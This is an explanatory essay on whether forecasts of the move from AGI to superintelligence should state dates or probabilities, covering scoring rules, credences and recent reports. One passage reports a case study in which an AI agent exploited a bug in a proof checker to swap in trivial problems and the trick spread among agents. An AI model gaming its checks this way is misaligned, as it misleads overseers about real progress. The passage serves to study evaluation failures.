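# Should Forecasts of the Transition from AGI to Superintelligence Give Dates or Probabilities?

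## What is being forecast, and the forms a forecast can take

In late 2026, people who study the future of AI disagreed about whether anyone can forecast its path from human-level ability to superintelligence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave 2027 as the likely year for AI that can take over AI research from the best human researchers, provided nobody deliberately slows development. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) said that nobody can yet reliably forecast how quickly AI will improve or where its abilities will level off.

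Genewein and colleagues use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system at about the level of a typical human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) to mean one that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The transition is the period between the first AGI and the first ASI. As a rough threshold, an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of experts who work together on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and should take at most a tenth of the time. Fixing the year of the technology keeps the standard constant, because the experts could otherwise build an ASI and hand it the task.

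The lower bar, AGI, is hard to place precisely. Existing models already exceed people at many tasks and fail at others, so the first AGI will already be superhuman in many respects, and observers may never agree on when it arrived. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside that hikers can see plainly from the valley, though they can't say at which step they entered it. A February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that frontier AI already counted as AGI. Ord would set the bar a bit higher, but accepts that the point is debatable.

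The date of ASI is the date of AGI plus the gap between them, so a forecaster has to estimate the gap separately, however doubtful the date of AGI is. Someone who expects no AGI before 2060 can still think that ASI would follow within months, because the world would by then have a lot of computing power to run it on. If research keeps getting harder, someone who thinks AGI is already here can expect a gap of decades.

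The AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, estimates the date of the starting milestone separately from the time between that milestone and ASI. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave a 50% chance that coding would be fully automated before mid-2032 and a 10% chance that it would happen after 2085. Lifland then gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow within one year and a 60% chance within three, counting from automated coding rather than from AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a colleague in the group, had limited trust in the model's starting date and less in its estimate of the speed afterwards.

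### Six ways to answer "when?"

The simplest form is a point forecast, a single date such as "ASI in 2035". It doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Read strictly, the forecast is wrong if ASI comes in 2034, and nobody knows what would refute a looser reading because the forecaster hasn't said how many years off would still count as correct. Ord observes that academics may mean a named year as a midpoint, while most listeners take it as a deadline after which they can complain.

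A probability distribution spreads 100% over all possible dates and "never". Each of its numbers is a credence, a person's degree of belief stated as a probability. The median is the date with half of the probability on each side, and the mode is the single most likely date. The two can differ widely. Ord reproduces a distribution by Kokotajlo for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and a tenth of the probability lay beyond 2050.

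Newspapers have already confused these numbers. Kokotajlo led the writing of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which an intelligence explosion takes place in 2027. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project objected that several newspapers had compared the group's old mode with the output of a newer model run on median settings, and had reported the difference as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, but by less than reported, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

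A single event can rarely prove a probability distribution wrong. If ASI arrives in a year to which the forecaster gave a 2% chance, that is evidence against the forecast but doesn't refute it, since events with a 2% chance do happen. It would refute the forecast only if the forecaster had given that year a probability of zero.

Some forecasters offer a range of probabilities instead. Lifland and colleagues gave 35–65% for AI that outperforms top experts arriving before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. A range can mean that several people hold different credences or that one person declines to be more exact, and readers often can't tell which. It commits a forecaster to less than a single number would. One outcome cannot show that 35–65% was mistaken, but a long run of similar forecasts could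 if nine in ten of the events happened.

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. The forecast for 2027 is conditional because it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments pause AI development next year, the forecast will no longer apply, and it will have been neither right nor wrong. Conditional forecasts are legitimate, but the condition has to be precise. For example, the forecast should specify whether one company holding back a model for three months of safety tests counts as a substantial slowdown. Otherwise, the forecaster can use the ambiguity to excuse a wrong prediction.

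A forecaster can also rank outcomes without giving numbers. Ord describes cautious commentators who say that a wait of ten to twenty years is more likely than a wait of just a few. That ranking holds whether the chances are 51 to 49 or 95 to 5, which call for very different plans. No single outcome refutes a ranking, because the less likely outcome sometimes happens. But a ranking can contradict someone else's number. Anyone who thinks ASI will more likely than not take more than five years is putting the chance of ASI within five years below 50%.

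The last form is the scenario, an internally consistent account of one possible future, with or without a likelihood attached. Without a likelihood, a scenario claims only that events could unfold this way. It would be wrong if it contradicted itself or included a step that physics or economics rules out, but not merely because its dates passed without the events happening. Adding detail also makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Ord notes that many outlets reported *AI 2027*, an illustrative scenario, as a sharp prediction.

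### Calibration and scoring

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. A forecaster who knows that it rains on a third of days can give a one-third chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

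A scoring rule grades each forecast against what happened. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces these rules to meteorology, and credits the best-known one for yes-or-no events to a 1950 paper by Brier. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who gives 80% to some milestone arriving before 2029:

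- If it arrives, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Saying 50% would have earned 0.25 either way.

The rule also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 by reporting 80%. Reporting either 100% or 60% would give a worse expected score of 0.20. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) defines a strictly proper scoring rule as one under which forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting their true belief.

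Rankings and scenarios without likelihoods cannot be scored this way. A point forecast is a little better, since one can count the years by which it missed. A distribution over dates can be scored on several questions (ASI before 2028? before 2030?), but they all concern the same event, so one surprise can make many of the answers wrong at once. The larger difficulty is the lack of outcomes to score against. Weather forecasters get a result every day, whereas the first ASI can arrive only once. Even for AGI, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organization RAND, that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration. In the meantime, forecasters can score predictions of nearer milestones, on the assumption that skill at those carries over.

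### Date plus gap, worked through

Suppose AGI arrives in 2028, 2032 or 2040, with equal probability, and the gap to ASI is either 1 year or 10 years, also with equal probability. If the length of the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, there are six possible dates for ASI, each with a probability of one in six. In reality the two might be related, because a late AGI could start with far more hardware and so move faster.

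| AGI arrives | ASI after a 1-year gap | ASI after a 10-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2029 | 2038 |
| 2032 | 2033 | 2042 |
| 2040 | 2041 | 2050 |

The six dates are equally likely, so there is no mode. Their average is just under 2039. Three fall in 2038 or earlier and three in 2041 or later, so any date between the third and fourth is a median, and the usual convention of taking their midpoint gives the middle of 2039. A forecaster pressed for a single date would reasonably say 2039, even though ASI cannot arrive that year under these assumptions.

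That answer leaves out a one-in-three chance of ASI by 2033, a one-in-six chance that it takes until 2050, and the length of the transition. If AGI arrived in 2028 and ASI in 2038, the transition would take ten years, but if AGI arrived in 2040 and ASI in 2041, it would take only one. A government that wants to know how long it will have to adapt after AGI appears needs a separate forecast of that gap, because even a full distribution of ASI dates doesn't show how long the gap will be.

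If AGI arrives in 2028, the first unknown is resolved and only two of the six dates remain possible, 2029 and 2038, with even odds. The forecaster has still learned nothing about the length of the gap between AGI and superintelligence.

Now suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance that ASI never follows, perhaps because progress stalls for good somewhere above human level. The six dates then share the other 90%, at 15% each. The cumulative probability is 15% by 2029, 30% by 2033, 45% by 2038 and 60% by 2041, so the median is 2041. The mean is no longer defined, because averaging the dates requires a number for "never" and every choice gives a different result. If "never" counts as the year 3000, the mean is 2135, and if it counts as the year 10,000, the mean is 2835. The median is 2041 in both cases. A larger chance of "never" would push the median later, to 2042 once that chance passed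 25% and to 2050 once it passed 40%, and there would be no median date once it passed one half. Averaging only the cases in which ASI does arrive still gives just under 2039, but that is a conditional forecast and its author ought to label it as one.

### Which superintelligence?

Forecasters have not agreed on what ASI means, although everything above assumes a settled meaning. The AI Futures Project compares ASI with individuals, defining it as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional. Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with organizations. An AI might meet the first standard but not the second, because it could outperform every individual expert and still fall short of a research field of ten thousand people, which does things that no member could do alone.

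The gap between the two dates depends on how well large numbers of AIs can coordinate, which nobody has measured well. Genewein and colleagues count millions of copies of one system, working in parallel, as a single ASI. If the copies coordinate well, an AI that beats each expert could soon beat the experts' institutions too, and the two definitions would give almost the same date. If coordination becomes too difficult in large groups, the dates could be many years apart. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter test, which a system passes only if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference. They reject this test for their purposes, partly because it might be much harder to meet.

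Forecasts also differ in where the transition starts, because they define AGI differently. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The AI Futures Project uses the term only for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, so the transition it measures starts later and is shorter. Wording alone can shift a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

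Partly for these reasons, many forecasters predict a narrower development than ASI, namely AI that automates AI research. The usual milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), roughly AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Forecasters have direct evidence about this milestone, such as how well models write code and how much they speed up the work of AI companies. They have much less evidence of this kind about all the other tasks humans do. The AI Futures Project's model mainly tracks research automation and estimates general abilities only "very roughly".

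The other reason is that an SAR could set off recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Mowshowitz expects this to lead quickly to AI that can do everything else, and on that view the date of the SAR is most of what one needs to know. But even people who expect the SAR soon are uncertain how long the next step would take. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, going from SAR to ASI took only a few months in some runs, while in others the intelligence explosion stalled until more computing power was available. Someone could therefore accept a forecast of an SAR in 2027 and consistently expect ASI in the 2040s.

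## The case for withholding dates and probabilities

The most developed case for withholding numbers comes from inside a company that is trying to build AGI. Genewein and colleagues published *From AGI to ASI* in June 2026 and revised it in November. Its fourteen authors include Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They ask what could carry AI from human level to superintelligence, what could slow it down, and what research would show how much it would be slowed. They give no date for superintelligence and no probability that it will arrive by any date.

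They argue, roughly, that a forecast of the transition needs an account of what drives it. They identify four candidate drivers, only one of which has a past record to extrapolate from, and seven possible obstacles, each of which might be offset by something of unknown strength. They conclude that any number for the length of the transition would depend mostly on guesses about quantities nobody has measured, and that for now it makes more sense to measure them.

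### Four pathways, one with a record

Scaling (more computing power, larger models and more data) is the pathway with a track record. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Over the last decade, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and each year algorithms have needed only about a third of the previous year's computing power to get the same result. Together these rates give about 11-fold annual growth in effective compute, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold. If a company could afford to run only 1,000 copies of the first AGI, five years of tenfold growth would let it run 100 million.

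But this is a forecast of inputs. To forecast ASI from it, a forecaster has to know how much each tenfold increase improves ability. Each increase might add a fixed amount, which would make progress slow, or it might multiply ability. Researchers have fitted curves, known as scaling laws, to the performance of small models and used them to predict the performance of larger models of the same family. These predictions have been remarkably accurate, though the method has failed in other settings. There are also no data from general systems far above human level, so a forecaster has to extend the curve beyond the range of existing measurements.

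A paradigm shift would be a break with the current method, in which developers train a large transformer (a type of neural network) on human-produced data and then refine it. Genewein and colleagues distinguish such breaks from evolutions of the method, such as models that keep learning after release. Evolutions are fairly easy to foresee because large research teams are already working on them. Paradigm shifts are close to impossible to predict, and a forecast that extends past one has little content because the new method might need far less data or energy. Extrapolating from how often the field has changed its methods would give only a rough date for the next shift and no idea of its effects. This unpredictability may matter less than it seems, since most past gains in algorithmic efficiency came from many small changes rather than from a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

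Superintelligence could also come from groups of AGIs that work together as companies or markets do, even if no single system became much smarter than a person. Forecasters can estimate the number of copies from the growth of compute, but they can't yet estimate what those copies would achieve together, because that depends on how well the work can be divided and how much effort goes into coordination. Human groups also benefit from having members who know different things, and a million copies of one model might lack this advantage. Researchers could collect data on this fairly soon, because they can already run large groups of agents and measure how results change with group size. Genewein and colleagues hope this will produce "multi-agent scaling laws".

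Recursive self-improvement has the widest range of possible results. AI systems could produce better code, chip designs or training data for their successors. Groups of specialized AIs could also free up resources and reinvest them in larger groups. Growth could then become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself rises as the systems improve. But the gains could also level off, as they eventually did for AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by learning from games against itself.

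The four pathways can operate at the same time and speed one another up, so even good forecasts of each would not combine into a good forecast of the transition.

### Seven obstacles of unknown weight

Genewein and colleagues set a counterweight beside each obstacle:

| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | High-quality text may run out later this decade | Simulations, practice in interactive environments, improved model outputs |
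| Cost | Money, chips and energy may not keep growing fast enough | AI could earn enough to pay for more, and better algorithms need less |
| Limits of the current method | Large pretrained transformers may hit a ceiling | Developers may be able to keep extending the method |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Automated researchers could multiply the effort |
| Abstraction barrier | AI that learns from human concepts may be unable to form new ones | Systems could learn from raw sensor data, and groups could still outperform people |
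| Evaluation problem | Developers may have no reliable way to score superhuman work | AI could help write the tests, or developers could use open-ended goals |
| Deliberate slowdown | Governments or the public may hold AI back | Economic and military competition |

They treat the importance of each obstacle as an open research question because each has something to offset it. That alone is a weak reason, since most forecasts involve opposing forces. A better reason is that an obstacle's importance depends on which pathway turns out to matter. For example, cost could be decisive if progress comes only from scaling but marginal if it comes from better algorithms.

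Genewein and colleagues do have views on some of the weights, including how much it matters that research gets harder. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training people takes years, but if AI could do the work, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would supply 18 times as many artificial researchers in a little over a year. Genewein and colleagues add that a figure at constant cost should leave out the growth in spending. Their rates then give 4.5-fold annual growth (1.5 × 3), and the wait becomes almost two years, which is still short. They conclude that harder research may be only a minor obstacle. But the calculation covers only the thinking. Experiments also take time, and how much they would delay such a workforce is unknown.

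### No precedent for recursive self-improvement

Epidemic forecasters can draw on earlier epidemics, but AI has never taken over the whole of AI research, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how fast that process would go. Whether the transition takes months or decades depends in large part on how the process behaves.

The best reply, which draws on Genewein and colleagues' own examples, is that weak versions of the recursive improvement loop are already running. AI systems help write research code, tune training settings and design chips, and one system, AlphaEvolve, uses language models to search for new algorithms. Researchers can measure how much this help speeds up their work and whether each gain leads to a larger or smaller one. Genewein and colleagues want "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would supply the missing record.

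That reply only partly succeeds. In the weak loops, people still choose many of the questions and check many of the results, which limits how fast the loops can run. A loop without people could run much faster, or it could go wrong in ways that they now catch, and measurements of the weak loops may be little help in predicting either. The record will also be most informative when AI already does most of the research and there is less time to use a forecast. Lack of precedent is therefore a good reason to be very unsure how fast the transition will be. Showing that nobody should express this uncertainty as a probability requires a further argument, and philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether any such argument works.

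### Two growth rates in a race

AI makes research faster, while research problems get harder as the easy ones run out. Both effects can grow exponentially, and Genewein and colleagues point out that the long-run result depends on the difference between the two rates. Suppose AI adds 40% a year to research output and rising difficulty takes away 38%, for a net gain of about two points. If each estimate could be off by three points, the true figure could be anywhere from a loss of four points to a gain of eight. Progress would fade at the low end and accelerate at the high end, but the two would look much alike in the first few years. The rates can also change, for example after a breakthrough.

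This problem matters mainly when the two rates are close. If AI doubled research output every year while difficulty rose as before, we could tell which effect was stronger without precise measurements. Genewein and colleagues show that nobody knows whether the rates are close.

A forecaster who doesn't know the difference can still run a range of values through a growth model and report the resulting spread of dates. The spread might be very wide, which would show readers how little the data constrain the forecast. Genewein and colleagues similarly recommend a range of quantitative models, including models that estimate their own uncertainty, and frequent revision.

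### What a median leaves out

Errors in a growth rate compound quickly. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it will grow 10,000-fold in four years. At a fivefold rate it would grow 625-fold, and at a twentyfold rate 160,000-fold. Genewein and colleagues conclude that with margins this wide the mean or median "may not be very informative for decision-making". They are right about the median, which, like any single date, doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. A median of fifteen years could describe a transition that will almost certainly take about fifteen years or one that could take one year or fifty, and a government should prepare differently for each.

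Ord answers in *Broad timelines* that forecasters should keep the distribution but make it broad. Very capable and well-informed people disagree about when advanced AI will come, and many of them hold broad distributions themselves. Anyone who holds a narrow range of years has to assume that these people, many of whom know things from other fields, have almost no chance of understanding the question better.

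In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of scientific progress. Ord also said "we don't know" and could not rule out its arrival within nine months. Ord wanted governments to hedge against early arrival and to start on treaties and institutions that could take many years to build. Both recommendations depend on the spread of the distribution and make little use of the median, so someone who had seen only the median could not have worked them out.

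So the trouble with medians is a reason to publish the whole distribution, not to publish nothing. A defender of withholding could answer that the tails matter most and are the hardest part to estimate. If a planner needs to know whether the chance of ASI within a year of AGI is 2% or 20%, a forecaster's guess may not help much. But a planner deciding how much to spend on that possibility has to guess its probability anyway, and others can't criticize the guess unless it is written down.

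### No measure of general ability above human level

People may not be able to tell when ASI has arrived. Genewein and colleagues accept that their comparison with large groups of experts would be impractical as a test. Ordinary benchmarks compare AI systems with human answers, so they stop being informative once the systems get nearly everything right. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical test of general ability beyond that level.

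Without a test, forecasters would have no trend to extrapolate and no clear way to tell afterwards who was right. AI development might also slow, because developers need a score to improve against.

Scores can mislead even while they still work. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the conference organizers and finally staged a boycott, but they could not punish the cheats. The checker's results alone would have looked like a burst of mathematical progress.

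The candidate replacements for human comparison each have limits. Chess engines are far stronger than any person, so programmers rank them by having them play one another. Other contests could rank AI systems the same way, but they would show only which system is stronger, not whether either could outperform a research field of ten thousand people. Test designers could also measure how well a system compresses data, which requires finding patterns in it, and they can generate patterns of any complexity. But compressing data is very different from running a company or curing a disease. A third option is to track economic productivity, but productivity depends on laws and on how quickly firms adopt AI, so it could lag years behind ability.

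Still, a forecast needs only an event that people can agree has happened, not a general scale of intelligence. A panel could choose twenty problems that have each gone unsolved despite a decade of work by a large field, and ask when AI will have solved fifteen of them. The question would have a clear answer, though it would be an incomplete test of ASI.

The measurement problem is most serious if the transition is short. Suppose observers can date the arrival of AGI and of ASI only to within three years either way. They could still tell a thirty-year transition from a ten-year one, but not a five-year transition from a one-year one.

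### Rankings and cautious phrases

Genewein and colleagues support quantitative forecasting. They want researchers to identify quantities that can be tracked, such as the cost of computation, model how these affect one another, combine many models into an ensemble, and revise it as data come in. They expect this to become a substantial research field. They also recommend keeping a varied set of scenarios and updating their relative plausibility.

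It is hard to do all this without producing probabilities. Suppose an ensemble contains three models, weighted 50%, 30% and 20%, that give ASI a 60%, 20% and 5% chance of following AGI within five years. The combined forecast is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 37%. The modelers could withhold that figure until better measurements make the weights less arbitrary. This seems the most defensible version of the position, but it is an objection to the quality of present numbers, so it would weaken as the measurements improved.

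Genewein and colleagues also think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely to either plateau before AGI or pass fairly smoothly to weak ASI than to stall at human level. A stall at exactly that point would require several of the obstacles to be insurmountable. Their ranking is a forecast conditional on there being no intelligence explosion, which they can't rule out and which could make the transition quite rapid.

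It also limits how probable a stall can be. If they mean that the other two outcomes together are likelier than a stall, the probability of a stall must be below one half. If they mean that each is likelier than a stall, it must be below one third, and a move to weak ASI would be more likely than not once AGI had arrived.

Their ranking amounts to a loose statement of probability, but their remark about dates hardly does. They write that reaching ASI "within the next decade or two" is a possibility that "cannot easily be dismissed". Someone who gives this a 5% chance could agree, and so could someone who gives it 90%. Only someone who put the chance near zero would have to object, and it's unclear how near. Readers tend to supply a probability themselves. The technology newsletter Faster, Please!, in *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* (2026), introduced the sentence as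 "the good news", which treats it as something close to a hopeful prediction.

Legg has given numbers outside the paper. In an interview that The Decoder covered in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg expected full AGI to follow minimal AGI by three to six years. Legg's minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people perform, so it is close to what Genewein and colleagues call AGI. Full AGI would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, which puts it above their AGI but short of an ASI that outperforms whole organizations. Legg has therefore put a range on an early part of the transition. The other thirteen authors may not share this estimate, and the later part could still be much harder to forecast, but Legg's range makes it harder to read the paper as claiming that numbers about the transition are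 meaningless.

### Predictable outcomes with unpredictable timing

In *Resources for Introduction*, the first online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish easy calls from hard calls. They think it is an easy call that smarter-than-human AI would be lethally dangerous. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, they class the date when such AI will be developed as a hard call and don't try to predict it.

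Their main example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to foresee nuclear chain reactions and who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939. He could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years, although this would have been very valuable to know. They also point to the forecasting website Metaculus, where the community's estimate for the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. They stress that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it is far away. People may get no clear warning, so a government that waits for a date before it acts may never act.

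Yudkowsky took a similar view of prediction in an older post, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, which recommends asking which outcomes are possible and which are ruled out, instead of what will happen. On this view, only a few claims about the future must be true, and most of the rest is hard to predict.

Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about the outcome and want governments to act while the date is still unknown. Genewein and colleagues are much less sure. They don't know whether AI will plateau or what an ASI could do, and they want research that would reduce the uncertainty.

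Their argument works well against demands for a precise date but is weaker against probabilities. Physicists can't say when a particular radioactive atom will decay, yet they can state exactly how likely it is to decay within a year. Szilard, too, could have given a rough probability that someone would build a bomb within ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that physicists base their probabilities on watching enormous numbers of atoms decay, and nobody has watched a world build superintelligence. But they make a loose probability judgment themselves when they write that there is "a strong chance" nobody will know the date until it is too late for an international response.

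The argument also depends on the outcome being easy to predict. Kraus (2025) disputes this in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book. If smarter-than-human AI were certain to be lethal, governments would have reason to prevent it whatever the date. If that is uncertain, a government might prefer to wait for better evidence, and then it needs some idea of how long it can safely wait.

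## The case for stating probabilities

People who publish probabilities for a short transition to ASI rely on the subjective view of probability, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. On this view, a probability is a person's degree of belief, measured by their willingness to bet. If probabilities could come only from counting past cases, as with the decay of radioactive atoms, nobody could give one for a short transition.

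A bet can give a probability a definite meaning, even for an event that can happen only once. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that ASI will arrive within five years of AGI would consider 30 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it does and nothing otherwise. They would be as willing to sell the bet at that price as to buy it, and they don't need a record of earlier transitions to name the price. The bet is an idealization, since a person who expects ASI to make money worthless has little reason to buy it at any price.

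### The Dutch book argument

A forecaster's credences should be consistent with one another, and the usual argument for this is that a bookmaker could otherwise guarantee the forecaster a loss. Suppose a forecaster gives a 51% chance that ASI arrives within five years of AGI and a 51% chance that it doesn't, to use the numbers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. The forecaster should be willing to pay 51 cents for a $1 bet on each outcome, or $1.02 in all. Exactly one bet will pay out, so the forecaster loses two cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If both credences were 45%, the bookmaker could buy the two bets from the forecaster for 90 cents and collect $1.

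A bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against anyone whose credences break the rules of probability, meaning a set of bets that the person considers fair but that together guarantee them a loss. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved in 1955 that, with some restrictions on the bets, no bookmaker can do this to someone whose credences obey the rules.

Stating probabilities makes it easier to notice when answers to separate questions are inconsistent. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and thinks that, if it comes by then, there is a 50% chance of ASI within the following five years. These answers imply at least a 30% chance (0.6 × 0.5) of ASI by the end of 2035. If the same person has said 20% elsewhere, at least one of the three numbers has to change. If they had answered "quite possible", "uncertain" and "unlikely" instead, they might never have noticed the inconsistency.

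Coherence doesn't make a forecast accurate, though. If one forecaster gives 99% to ASI following AGI within a week and 1% to everything else, and another reverses those numbers, both are coherent but one will be badly wrong. The argument also doesn't require anyone to have a credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can always avoid a sure loss by refusing to bet, so Genewein and colleagues don't face one when they decline to give a number. Anyone who wants a number from them needs to explain how it would be useful.

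### How people read "likely"

One practical reason to use numbers is that people disagree about what words for probability mean. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski described an online quiz that asked people to put percentages on 19 common phrases, and Thimons (2026) tabulated 5,174 people's answers in *Tidy Tuesday*. The ranges below leave out the lowest and highest tenths of the answers.

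| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |

In the UK, "realistic possibility" officially means 40–50%, so the typical participant read it as more probable than an official using it would have intended. Most participants were well-educated native English speakers, and the general public might disagree even more.

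People agreed fairly well about what "almost certain" means, and they agreed about "likely" more than its critics might expect. They disagreed most about phrases that mean only that something is possible, which cautious writers prefer. The quiz did not include Genewein and colleagues' remark that ASI within a decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed". If people read it roughly as they read "could happen", some will take it to mean a 15% chance and others a 60% chance.

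Publishing a glossary of probability words doesn't help much. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. With words alone, the participants' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. With a link to a table of official meanings, the overlap was only 39%, partly because only about half opened the table. It rose to 66% when the numbers were in brackets beside the words, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A writer can therefore keep the words if the numbers are right next to them.

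Analysts often resist stating numerical probabilities because a percentage looks as if someone had calculated it. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit where Barnes promoted using numbers alongside words for probability from 2004 to 2011. Members of the unit objected at first, then got used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgments behind them.

Forecasters can score a probability for accuracy, which they can't do with a claim that ASI "could" follow quickly. Probabilities also make it easier to find where two people disagree. Suppose forecasters A and B both give ASI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. A gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and ASI a one-in-three chance of following within five years. B gives AGI a one-in-three chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and ASI a 90% chance of following within five years. (For simplicity,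 both ignore the possibility that AGI comes after 2030 and ASI still arrives by 2035.) They agree on the chance of ASI by 2035 but disagree about how soon AGI will arrive and how quickly ASI would follow. If AGI arrived at the end of 2030, A's forecast for ASI by 2035 would rise only to 33%, while B's would rise to 90%. If both had written only that ASI by 2035 was "possible but unlikely", readers would not have known that they disagreed.

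Stating a probability doesn't remove every misunderstanding. When Lina Khan was chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, she gave a 15% chance of AI doom and described this as techno-optimistic, which bewildered experts. Everyone understood the number, but they had very different ideas of what counts as a small chance of catastrophe.

### What a number needs behind it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use Khan's remark as an example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), a thorough critique of such numbers. They object to governments basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct. They write that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without evidence. A forecaster can persuade a skeptic with past cases, a trustworthy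 model or a good forecasting record, and they think all three are missing for AI extinction.

Car insurers can estimate risk from past cases because they have data on many similar drivers. A set of similar cases is called a reference class, and extinction caused by AI doesn't have one. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these helps much in predicting whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

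A model can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small ones, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and there is no comparable theory of either.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at calling elections doesn't transfer to events as unusual as extinction, and that a forecaster's record is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would come out ahead under the Brier score, or a hundred million under the logarithmic score, a common alternative. A forecaster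 who puts extinction at 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record.

They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials who act on a probability must be able to explain it to the public. They don't object to forecasts as an academic exercise or as an aid to private decisions, and they aren't asking forecasters to stop publishing.

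The problem with rare events mostly goes away when the question is how long the transition will take, because the probabilities in dispute are usually not tiny. If one forecaster says 30%, another says 60%, and 30% is right, about 25 independent questions of that kind would usually be enough to show which forecaster is better. The problem remains only for extreme possibilities, such as a transition of less than a week.

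Narayanan and Kapoor also exempt forecasts of AI milestones. They accept that someone who has predicted earlier milestones well will probably do well on later ones, and both AGI and ASI are milestones. But they worry that the outcomes being forecast are ambiguous. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the number but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. A forecast of ASI could mean just as little if its author defined ASI by a convenient test.

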